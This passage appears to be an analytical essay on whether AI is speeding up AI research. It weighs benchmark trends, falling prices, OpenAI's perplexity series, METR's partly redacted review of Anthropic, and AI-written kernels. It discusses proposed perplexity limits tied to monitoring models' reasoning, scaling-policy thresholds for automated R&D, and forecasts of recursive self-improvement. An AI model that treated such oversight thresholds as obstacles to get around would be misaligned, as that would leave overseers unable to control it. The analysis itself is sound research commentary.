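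Marcus replied that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, citing a chart by Naam. Epoch hadn't scored the model, so Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale and got about 161. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this estimate may be slightly too high. Epoch's trend for early April was about 159.5, with a range from 157 to 164, so Mythos Preview was only about 1.5 points above the trend and within the range.

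The two sides used the same data, but one compared the new model with Opus 4.6 and the other compared it with the industry's trend. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, about two points below the trend. Anthropic reached 161 two months later, while the trend would have risen by less than two and a half points in that time. Anthropic therefore made about five months' progress, at the trend's rate, in two months, which moved it from a little below the trend to a little above it.

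METR's 80% horizon also points to a jump. It was about one hour for Opus 4.6, and Todd projected about six hours for Mythos Preview. Naam puts the result at four hours, though he gave three in his September essay. Four hours is less than Todd projected, but it is about four times the Opus 4.6 figure after only two months. With a doubling time of four months, that increase would take eight months.

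Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, considers four explanations. Mythos Preview may have been a fluke, helped by Anthropic catching up. It may have come from an unusually large training run, since it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times the size. AI may have learned general skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd finds the first two most plausible. He thinks the researchers' true productivity gain was nearer 1.6x than the 4x they reported, and that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret.

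Later releases fit a one-off jump better than a new, faster trend for the industry. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend line. If the frontier had climbed from 161 at 28.8 points a year, it would have reached about 173 by early September, but Astra scored 167.

Over a longer period, however, Anthropic's released models improved quickly. Their scores rose by 14 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then at a rate of 23 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. About a quarter of the second gain was catching up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been three points ahead of Opus 4.5. Without those three points, the rate would have been about 17 points a year. But catching up could itself be a result of research acceleration, because a company would also catch up if its researchers got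 more help from AI than their rivals did.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Public scores depend on when companies release their models as well as on how fast they improve them. If a laboratory always releases a model two months after finishing it, its public scores rise as fast as its private ones, but two months later. If the delay grows, the public scores rise more slowly than the private ones.

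Suppose a laboratory's best internal model has been gaining 14 points a year, and the laboratory releases each model two months after finishing it. AI then doubles the pace to 28 points a year, but over the next twelve months the release delay grows to seven months, perhaps because stronger models need more safety testing. At the end of that year, the best public model is the one the laboratory finished five months after the speed-up began. It is 14 points better than the best public model of a year earlier, so the public trend hasn't changed, even though research has been twice as fast for a year.

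Conversely, a laboratory that cuts its release delay from seven months to two will seem to speed up even if it is developing models no faster. Neither effect can last indefinitely, but the data for this period cover only a year or two, so either could distort the trend.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it publicly, so looking only at public models can miss progress. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), citing METR's assessment, reports that with those models included, the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

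## Falling prices and more efficient training

Research can also make an existing level of capability cheaper. If AI has sped up research, costs should be falling faster too. Prices are a useful measure of this because they are public.

It helps to distinguish two kinds of price and two amounts of computing. The most visible is the price per token at a fixed capability, because customers usually pay by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. The price per completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. The two amounts of computing are the amount needed to train a model to a fixed capability and the amount needed to run it afterwards. Both affect prices, but prices also include the seller's profit.

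The price per token and the price per task can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new model costs half as much per token as an old one but uses six times as many tokens per task because it reasons at length. Each task then costs three times as much.

### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that could match the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted trend for that score is a 40-fold fall per year. Across all the scores, the trends ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold, or 200-fold using only data since January 2024.

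The fastest price falls were measured over very short periods. Epoch's trend line for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions falls almost 900-fold a year, but it is based on four models released within seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold. Epoch was unsure whether the fastest falls would last.

Token prices also don't reflect how many tokens newer models use for their long reasoning. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI corrected for this in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) by counting the tokens each model used on five benchmarks. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 reached one score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 per question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached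 the same score for $0.0004.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* puts the average fall at 66% a quarter at that point and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75x and 5x a year. A sample with many recently reached scores will therefore show a faster fall than a sample of older ones, even if laboratories are cutting costs no faster than before. This may partly explain why Epoch found a faster median fall in token prices on recent data.

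Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, they found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They say this is lower than Epoch's figures for tokens because they counted the extra tokens, left out the earliest years, and had far more models per benchmark. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

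*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. Its price index, built from about 500 models, compares average posted prices from month to month after adjusting for capability. The index fell by about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. Average posted prices rose slightly, so the whole fall came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. Much of the gap with Epoch's estimate arises because Epoch assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. But even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% a year for one level and 57% for another in Zhu's data.

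Zhu's estimate also depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models. Six of the benchmarks that link old models to new ones showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut one version of the estimated fall from 59% a year to 32%. The ECI uses a similar scale, so leaked questions could distort its slope too.

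Zhu has withdrawn a result on the price per completed task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied to every earlier month, and the data can't show whether the price rose or fell.

### Five causes of a price fall

Prices can fall because chips do more computing per dollar or because sellers accept thinner profit margins. They can also fall through distillation, in which a laboratory trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The remaining causes are better algorithms that people find and better algorithms that AI finds. Only the last is research done by AI. (Distillation uses AI as a source of training data, which is a different job.)

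A fall in price reveals little about AI's contribution. Suppose a company sells a batch of work for $10, and the computing costs it $5.

| What changes | Cost of computing | Markup | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5.00 | 2x | $10.00 |
| Chips do 1.25 times as much per dollar | $4.00 | 2x | $8.00 |
| Distillation halves the computing needed | $2.00 | 2x | $4.00 |
| Staff find algorithms that are 2.5 times as efficient | $0.80 | 2x | $1.60 |
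| Competition squeezes the markup | $0.80 | 1.25x | $1.00 |

The price has fallen tenfold without AI making any of the improvements. Customers would see the same prices if AI had found some of the better algorithms in the fourth row, for instance by writing faster kernels.

Gundlach and colleagues separated some of these causes using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The researchers divided the fall in open-weight prices by the improvement in hardware (about 1.3x a year) to estimate that the computing needed to run a model of fixed capability falls about 3x a year. They call this algorithmic progress, but it includes distillation and better training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the estimate a 90% interval from 1.5x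 to 6.8x.

Prices of closed models fell faster than those of open-weight ones, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition. Emberson and Roodman similarly suggest, without having tested it, that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Competition remained strong in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports.

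### Computing needed for training

Training efficiency is closer to what research produces, because no profit margin affects it. In the paper that set out the method behind the ECI, Epoch AI assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

C is a model's capability, F is the computing used to train it, k is how much capability extra computing adds, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, Epoch used families of Llama models from Meta. Each family has several sizes trained by the same recipe, so differences in capability within it should come from computing alone. The average k was 0.168. Epoch then calculated b for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

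The answer changes a great deal with the family used to estimate k.

| Family | k | Yearly fall in training computing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

A low k gives a high estimate because, if extra computing adds little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. Epoch is suspicious of the figure from LLaMA 3.1 but found no strong reason to drop it. Following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9x, with a range from 3x to 40x. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, which Epoch didn't have enough data to test.

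Epoch left out distilled models because their training computing doesn't include what was used to train the larger model they learned from. The exclusion matters for catch-up progress, in which a laboratory reaches a level that another has already reached. The later laboratory can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's answers, so it may need far less computing than the first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, has a higher estimate for catch-up progress than Epoch's 6x.

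Training was becoming more efficient long before AI could help. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of about 44, or 1.7x a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) recommended that researchers regularly report training efficiency. Regular reporting would have made a change of pace much easier to detect today.

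### What would point to AI

If costs fell faster after AI tools spread, that would be evidence that AI is speeding up research, provided the other causes stayed the same. Researchers could compare how much computing open-weight models from before and after 2025 need on the same chips, excluding distilled models. They would still have to account for growth in laboratories' research staff and chips, which could also make costs fall faster.

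If research has doubled in speed, costs should be falling much faster. A cost that used to fall 3-fold a year would now fall 9-fold. If research were 1.5 times as fast, that cost would fall about 5-fold a year, which is within the present uncertainty about the running cost of open-weight models.

The existing data don't show such a change. Token prices in Epoch's data fell faster after January 2024, but that was too early for AI tools to be a likely cause. Zhu's index fell in 2025 but not between January and July 2026, when staff at the laboratories were reporting their largest gains from AI. This is only weak evidence against acceleration, because strong demand could have kept prices up while the cost of computing continued to fall. Prices depend too indirectly on research to settle whether AI is speeding it up.

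### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure much closer to its own research. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

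$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI tests its models on part of its internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

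thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that perplexity hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-5.2 was still far more capable than GPT-4, mostly because of post-training and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Epoch AI explains that pressure from competitors had led OpenAI to focus on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5.

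Some of the flat stretch may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the score of a model that predicted the text equally well would worsen from 0.91 to about 1.00, which would hide real progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, also suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data.

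Log-perplexity can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only 15% if it were 0.30.

Pachocki proposes using perplexity to pace AI development because he expects it to remain informative as benchmarks saturate, and because it applies no matter how much of the research AI does. Developers would agree on a level of perplexity, together with other measurements, and commit not to pass it until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for passing it is having a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low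 score doesn't prove accuracy.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they use different tokenizers and test data. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring prediction per byte of text instead, which would correct for different tokenizers but not for different test data.

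The steep improvement in 2026 is what we would expect if AI were speeding up pretraining research. But OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only "in a smaller part to automation", though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI's explanation is fairly credible, since Pachocki's case for limits would be stronger if AI had caused most of the improvement. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics once the company upgraded to the model that scored about 0.76.

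The series also omits the compute used to train each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI could let others check this for its own models by publishing the training compute behind each score.

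## What METR found inside Anthropic

Only someone who can see a laboratory's internal records can tell how much of a model's improvement came from better research rather than bigger training runs. METR saw many of Anthropic's records between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up now came from AI.

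### What METR saw and what it could publish

According to METR's summary, which Zvi reprints, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for its internal models, past figures for training compute, and records of how efficient its algorithms had become in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also supplied headcounts, notes on which staff had produced which advances, surveys of uplift by team, counts of merged code, and its spending on running its own agents. METR interviewed about 15 employees on a wide range of topics, which were set in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones.

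METR calls this access unprecedented, though Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models. METR relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

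METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. The main estimate didn't depend on that check, but Anthropic could evidently narrow the review while it was under way.

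The result surprised METR's reviewers, who had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb Kwa uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Zvi. The reviewers are somewhat more credible because the evidence changed their minds, though they can still be wrong.

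### From benchmark scores to "twice as fast"

The public part of METR's case starts from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR plotted each Anthropic model's score against the date when most of the company's employees could use the model, which avoids the problem of release delays.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists four unreleased models in the data. Models 2, 3 and 4 (code names that Anthropic gave METR) finished training between July and October 2026. The fourth dates from 2022.

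METR then fitted a line with a bend at October 2025. The line is 1.9 times as steep after the bend as before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments that includes redrawn versions of METR's chart, gives the later slope as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the bend. By these estimates, Anthropic gained 29 points in the year to October 2026, which would have taken almost two years at the earlier rate. NDTV quotes a similar finding from METR, that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

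These slopes are almost the same as those from April, when placing the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 gave 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after. Few models had come out after the bend by then, so the later slope could easily have been a fluke, but it has changed little with another half-year of models. The other estimate from April, 67 points a year, came from placing the bend one model later, and it hasn't held up.

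The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or the way the index turns benchmark results into points.

The ratio depends heavily on that last choice. Suppose a model used to solve 80% of the tasks in a benchmark and its successor solves 90%. How much ability has risen depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are than the rest, so the index needs an assumption about how difficulty is spread among tasks. When METR tried other assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. This sensitivity is a bigger weakness than the confidence interval, because better measurements of the same models wouldn't fix it.

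#### A jump or a new pace

Claude Mythos Preview could have been a one-time jump in Anthropic's scores or the start of a lasting faster pace. In the six months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have gained about 7 or 8 further points at the old rate and about 14 or 15 at the new one. METR considers a lasting change more plausible now that it has the scores of newer unreleased models, all from that period.

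dprkay accepts that these models rule out a jump with nothing after it. But a substantial jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data well. On that reading the acceleration is real but smaller, and part of the past year's gain won't recur.

dprkay also points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and guesses that each pair shares the same pretraining. If so, they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. The gaps within the pairs are only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

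#### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says the ratios may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

If the earlier figures understate Anthropic's past progress, the old slope was steeper than it looks, and 1.9x is too high. For the ratio to be 1.4 with the same recent slope, the company would have had to gain about 21 points a year before October 2025, rather than 15. If other companies tune their models more, their scores are inflated and can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's, so 1.9x may be the better estimate. Running both old and new models on tests that no company could have trained for would help to distinguish these explanations.

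| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit, Anthropic's models only | 1.9x |
| The same fit, allowing for error in the models' scores | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| dprkay: a jump at Mythos Preview, then a new slope | 1.63x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x wouldn't surprise it |

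METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public analyses mostly give lower figures, so a reader who trusted only those might estimate a speedup of roughly 1.4x to 1.9x.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025 and helped produce the earlier slope, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

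To estimate roughly how much faster compute would have to grow, suppose that half of the old yearly gain came from training compute, that compute was tripling every year, and that each tripling adds the same number of points. For the total gain to double while the other half stayed the same, compute would have to contribute three times as much as before. That means three triplings a year, or 27-fold growth. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, and growth on that scale would be hard to miss.

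Other causes are harder to exclude. A laboratory can hire more researchers, give them more chips for experiments, or discover a good method without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

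METR estimates that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. This is a subjective judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain, based on interviews, surveys and records that readers mostly can't see. The surveys include the informal polls with an average answer of 12x, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

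The 80% can be turned into research acceleration as a ratio to the counterfactual. Set the old pace at 1 and the present pace at 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now run at 1.2, so

$$a = \frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$$

If AI were responsible for only 60% of the increase, the result would be 1.4x. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's lowest figure for the pace (1.3) gives 1.2x and its highest (3) gives 2.1x. So even if the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, METR's attribution implies that AI has somewhat less than doubled it.

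By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, an acceleration of 1.7x needs an uplift of about 2.5x. Kwa estimated the same uplift from the growth in Anthropic's merged code. Neither method is precise enough for the match to mean much, but by the same rule the 12x uplift from the polls would give an acceleration of 3.9x, well outside the range above.

#### The timing problem

AI is unlikely to have caused a bend in October 2025. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development as late as February 2026, by the company's own index. Faster research also takes time to produce a better model, because the results have to go into a training run first. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI's contribution has grown since.

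But then the other causes must have weakened as AI's help grew, or the slope would have kept getting steeper. That could have happened, since the gains from a new training method tend to run out, and AI may have begun to drive the growth just as they did. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. Still, the explanation works only if one cause replaced another without an obvious break in the line.

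nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. The industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's, after it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public ECI. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

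This is a strong objection to reading the bend itself as evidence of AI's help. One difficulty is that Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, eight months before the bend. But a first reasoning model doesn't require large-scale reinforcement learning, so the company might have expanded its use of reinforcement learning only later.

nostalgebraist and METR may not disagree much about 2025. They differ over what has kept the pace up in 2026. Anthropic's records of progress in reinforcement learning and pretraining could help to answer that, and METR reached its figure of 80% after seeing them. Readers have only METR's word for how to weigh them.

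### Assistance, autonomy and bottlenecks

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it could soon.

If AI mainly makes people faster, a shortage of something else could stop the acceleration from growing. METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data that might hold back further progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the assessment important partly because this finding means nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

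METR has little confidence in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and might have changed again with more. Anthropic then redacted the analysis, which is a particular loss because economists have little data on the question. Anthropic's records of staff, experiments and computing could considerably narrow the wide range of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

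Finding no bottlenecks to further progress also shows less than finding no bottlenecks to further acceleration. A laboratory could have enough chips to keep up its present pace for a year but too few to double that pace again. METR does think there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, because it saw neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns, but it says it may be missing important bottlenecks.

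Some forecasters have gone further. Todd extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both forecasts assume that a trend observed for months will continue for a year or more. METR's search for bottlenecks gives them some support, but not much beyond October 2027, the end of the period it considered.

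### Well-specified tasks and other work

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's narrower claim covers well-specified tasks, which are tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade, according to NewsBreak's copy of the AP story. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

This limit could make the estimate overstate general progress. The index could rise twice as fast while models' ability to choose a research direction improved at its old pace. METR's later finding that public models couldn't design useful evaluations is consistent with that. The benchmarks are also nearing saturation, so the newest models' scores depend on the few tests that remain hard.

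Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. But his comparison is mostly about the level of ability, while METR's estimate is about its rate of change. If benchmarks had always overstated ability by the same amount, the ratio of 1.9 would still be right.

The AECI could also understate AI's effects. METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions evidence that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. This can happen when a small improvement makes an agent reliable enough to use every day, when before it may have failed too often to be worth supervising.

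### The dispute over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day the assessment came out. In his post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving other companies "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had got this trade-off right, but said the company was still weighing it.

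The argument is stronger for descriptions of methods than for summary figures, such as the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues have asked every laboratory to publish. A rival that learned this figure would know how much improvement was possible but not how to achieve it.

McCandlish's defence also bears on the cause of the speed-up. Other laboratories already have capable coding agents, so if Anthropic's use of similar agents explained the whole speed-up, there would be less of a roadmap to hide. The secret may be an unusually good way of using agents, which would support METR's attribution to AI, or it may be training methods that people found, which would count against it.

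METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them. It said the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for a question this important. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything therefore might not settle the question, but it would let other experts debate those interpretations. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to obtain the full report.

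### Anthropic's own threshold

An observed or expected doubling of progress would cross the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy if it plausibly came from AI. METR describes this threshold as an early warning.

#### The February report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support this conclusion.

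METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small (20 people), the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 5% of the total, as a negative.

METR's more important criticism was that the report overlooked the period before full automation. AI could speed up research a great deal while people still did part of it, which could also be dangerous. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the published evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

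#### The August report

By August the question was whether the pace of progress had doubled. In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR could read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2.

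METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording put Anthropic below its own threshold, a distinction the evidence couldn't support because nobody can measure research acceleration to within 2%.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

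#### From system cards to the prospectus

Anthropic's estimates then rose quickly. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x, and METR's assessment raised this to 1.9x by including more internal models. These figures don't mean that the actual speed-up rose from 1.5x to 1.9x within weeks, because the first was a lower bound and each new model adds a data point to the short stretch after the bend, which can change the slope considerably.

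Cotra, who wasn't part of the team at Anthropic, read her colleagues' assessment alongside the scaling policy and thought the threshold had probably been passed. This is uncertain, partly because the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared the present with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate before AI began to help, the ratio to that rate would be lower. And if the estimate of 1.4x is right, observed progress is well short of double.

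Expected progress also counts toward the policy's threshold, which makes it easier to meet. On 10 November, ahead of a public share sale planned for later that month, Anthropic stated in the second amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress. This did not require Anthropic to claim that its observed pace had already doubled.

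## AI-written kernels and training code

Anthropic redacted most of what METR learned about how the company improved its models. More is public about one part of this work, writing faster kernels, because several companies and universities have published their results from using AI to do it.

Most of the computing in a language model goes into a few operations, mainly matrix multiplication. A chip can compute each operation in many ways that give the same result, and some are far faster than others. Moving data is often the slow part, because an AI chip has only a small amount of fast memory next to its arithmetic circuits. Most of its memory is slower and further away, so the circuits can sit idle until data arrives.

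A matrix-multiplication kernel therefore cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the fast memory. With square tiles of side t, multiplying two n × n matrices requires loading about 2n³/t numbers from slow memory, so doubling t halves the loading. But the size of the fast memory limits t, and the best tile size also depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip, and the operations before and after the multiplication.

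Experts take a long time to write good kernels by hand. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others. It appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, the model design that depends on this operation. A version for NVIDIA's Hopper chips came two years after the chips were released.

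A computer can check a new kernel by running it and the old version on the same random inputs, comparing the outputs and timing both. An AI system can therefore try many variants without a person judging each one.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that uses Gemini models to search for better programs in this way. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, describes the steps:

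1. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the program, and an evaluator (a second program that scores any version of the first).
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The system compiles the changed program, tests it and scores it.
5. The best correct versions go into the database, and the system returns to step 2.

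AlphaEvolve's database keeps the fastest program along with slower ones that differ in, for example, length or complexity, because a slower program may lead to a faster one later. If it kept only the fastest, the search could get stuck on a design that no small change improves.

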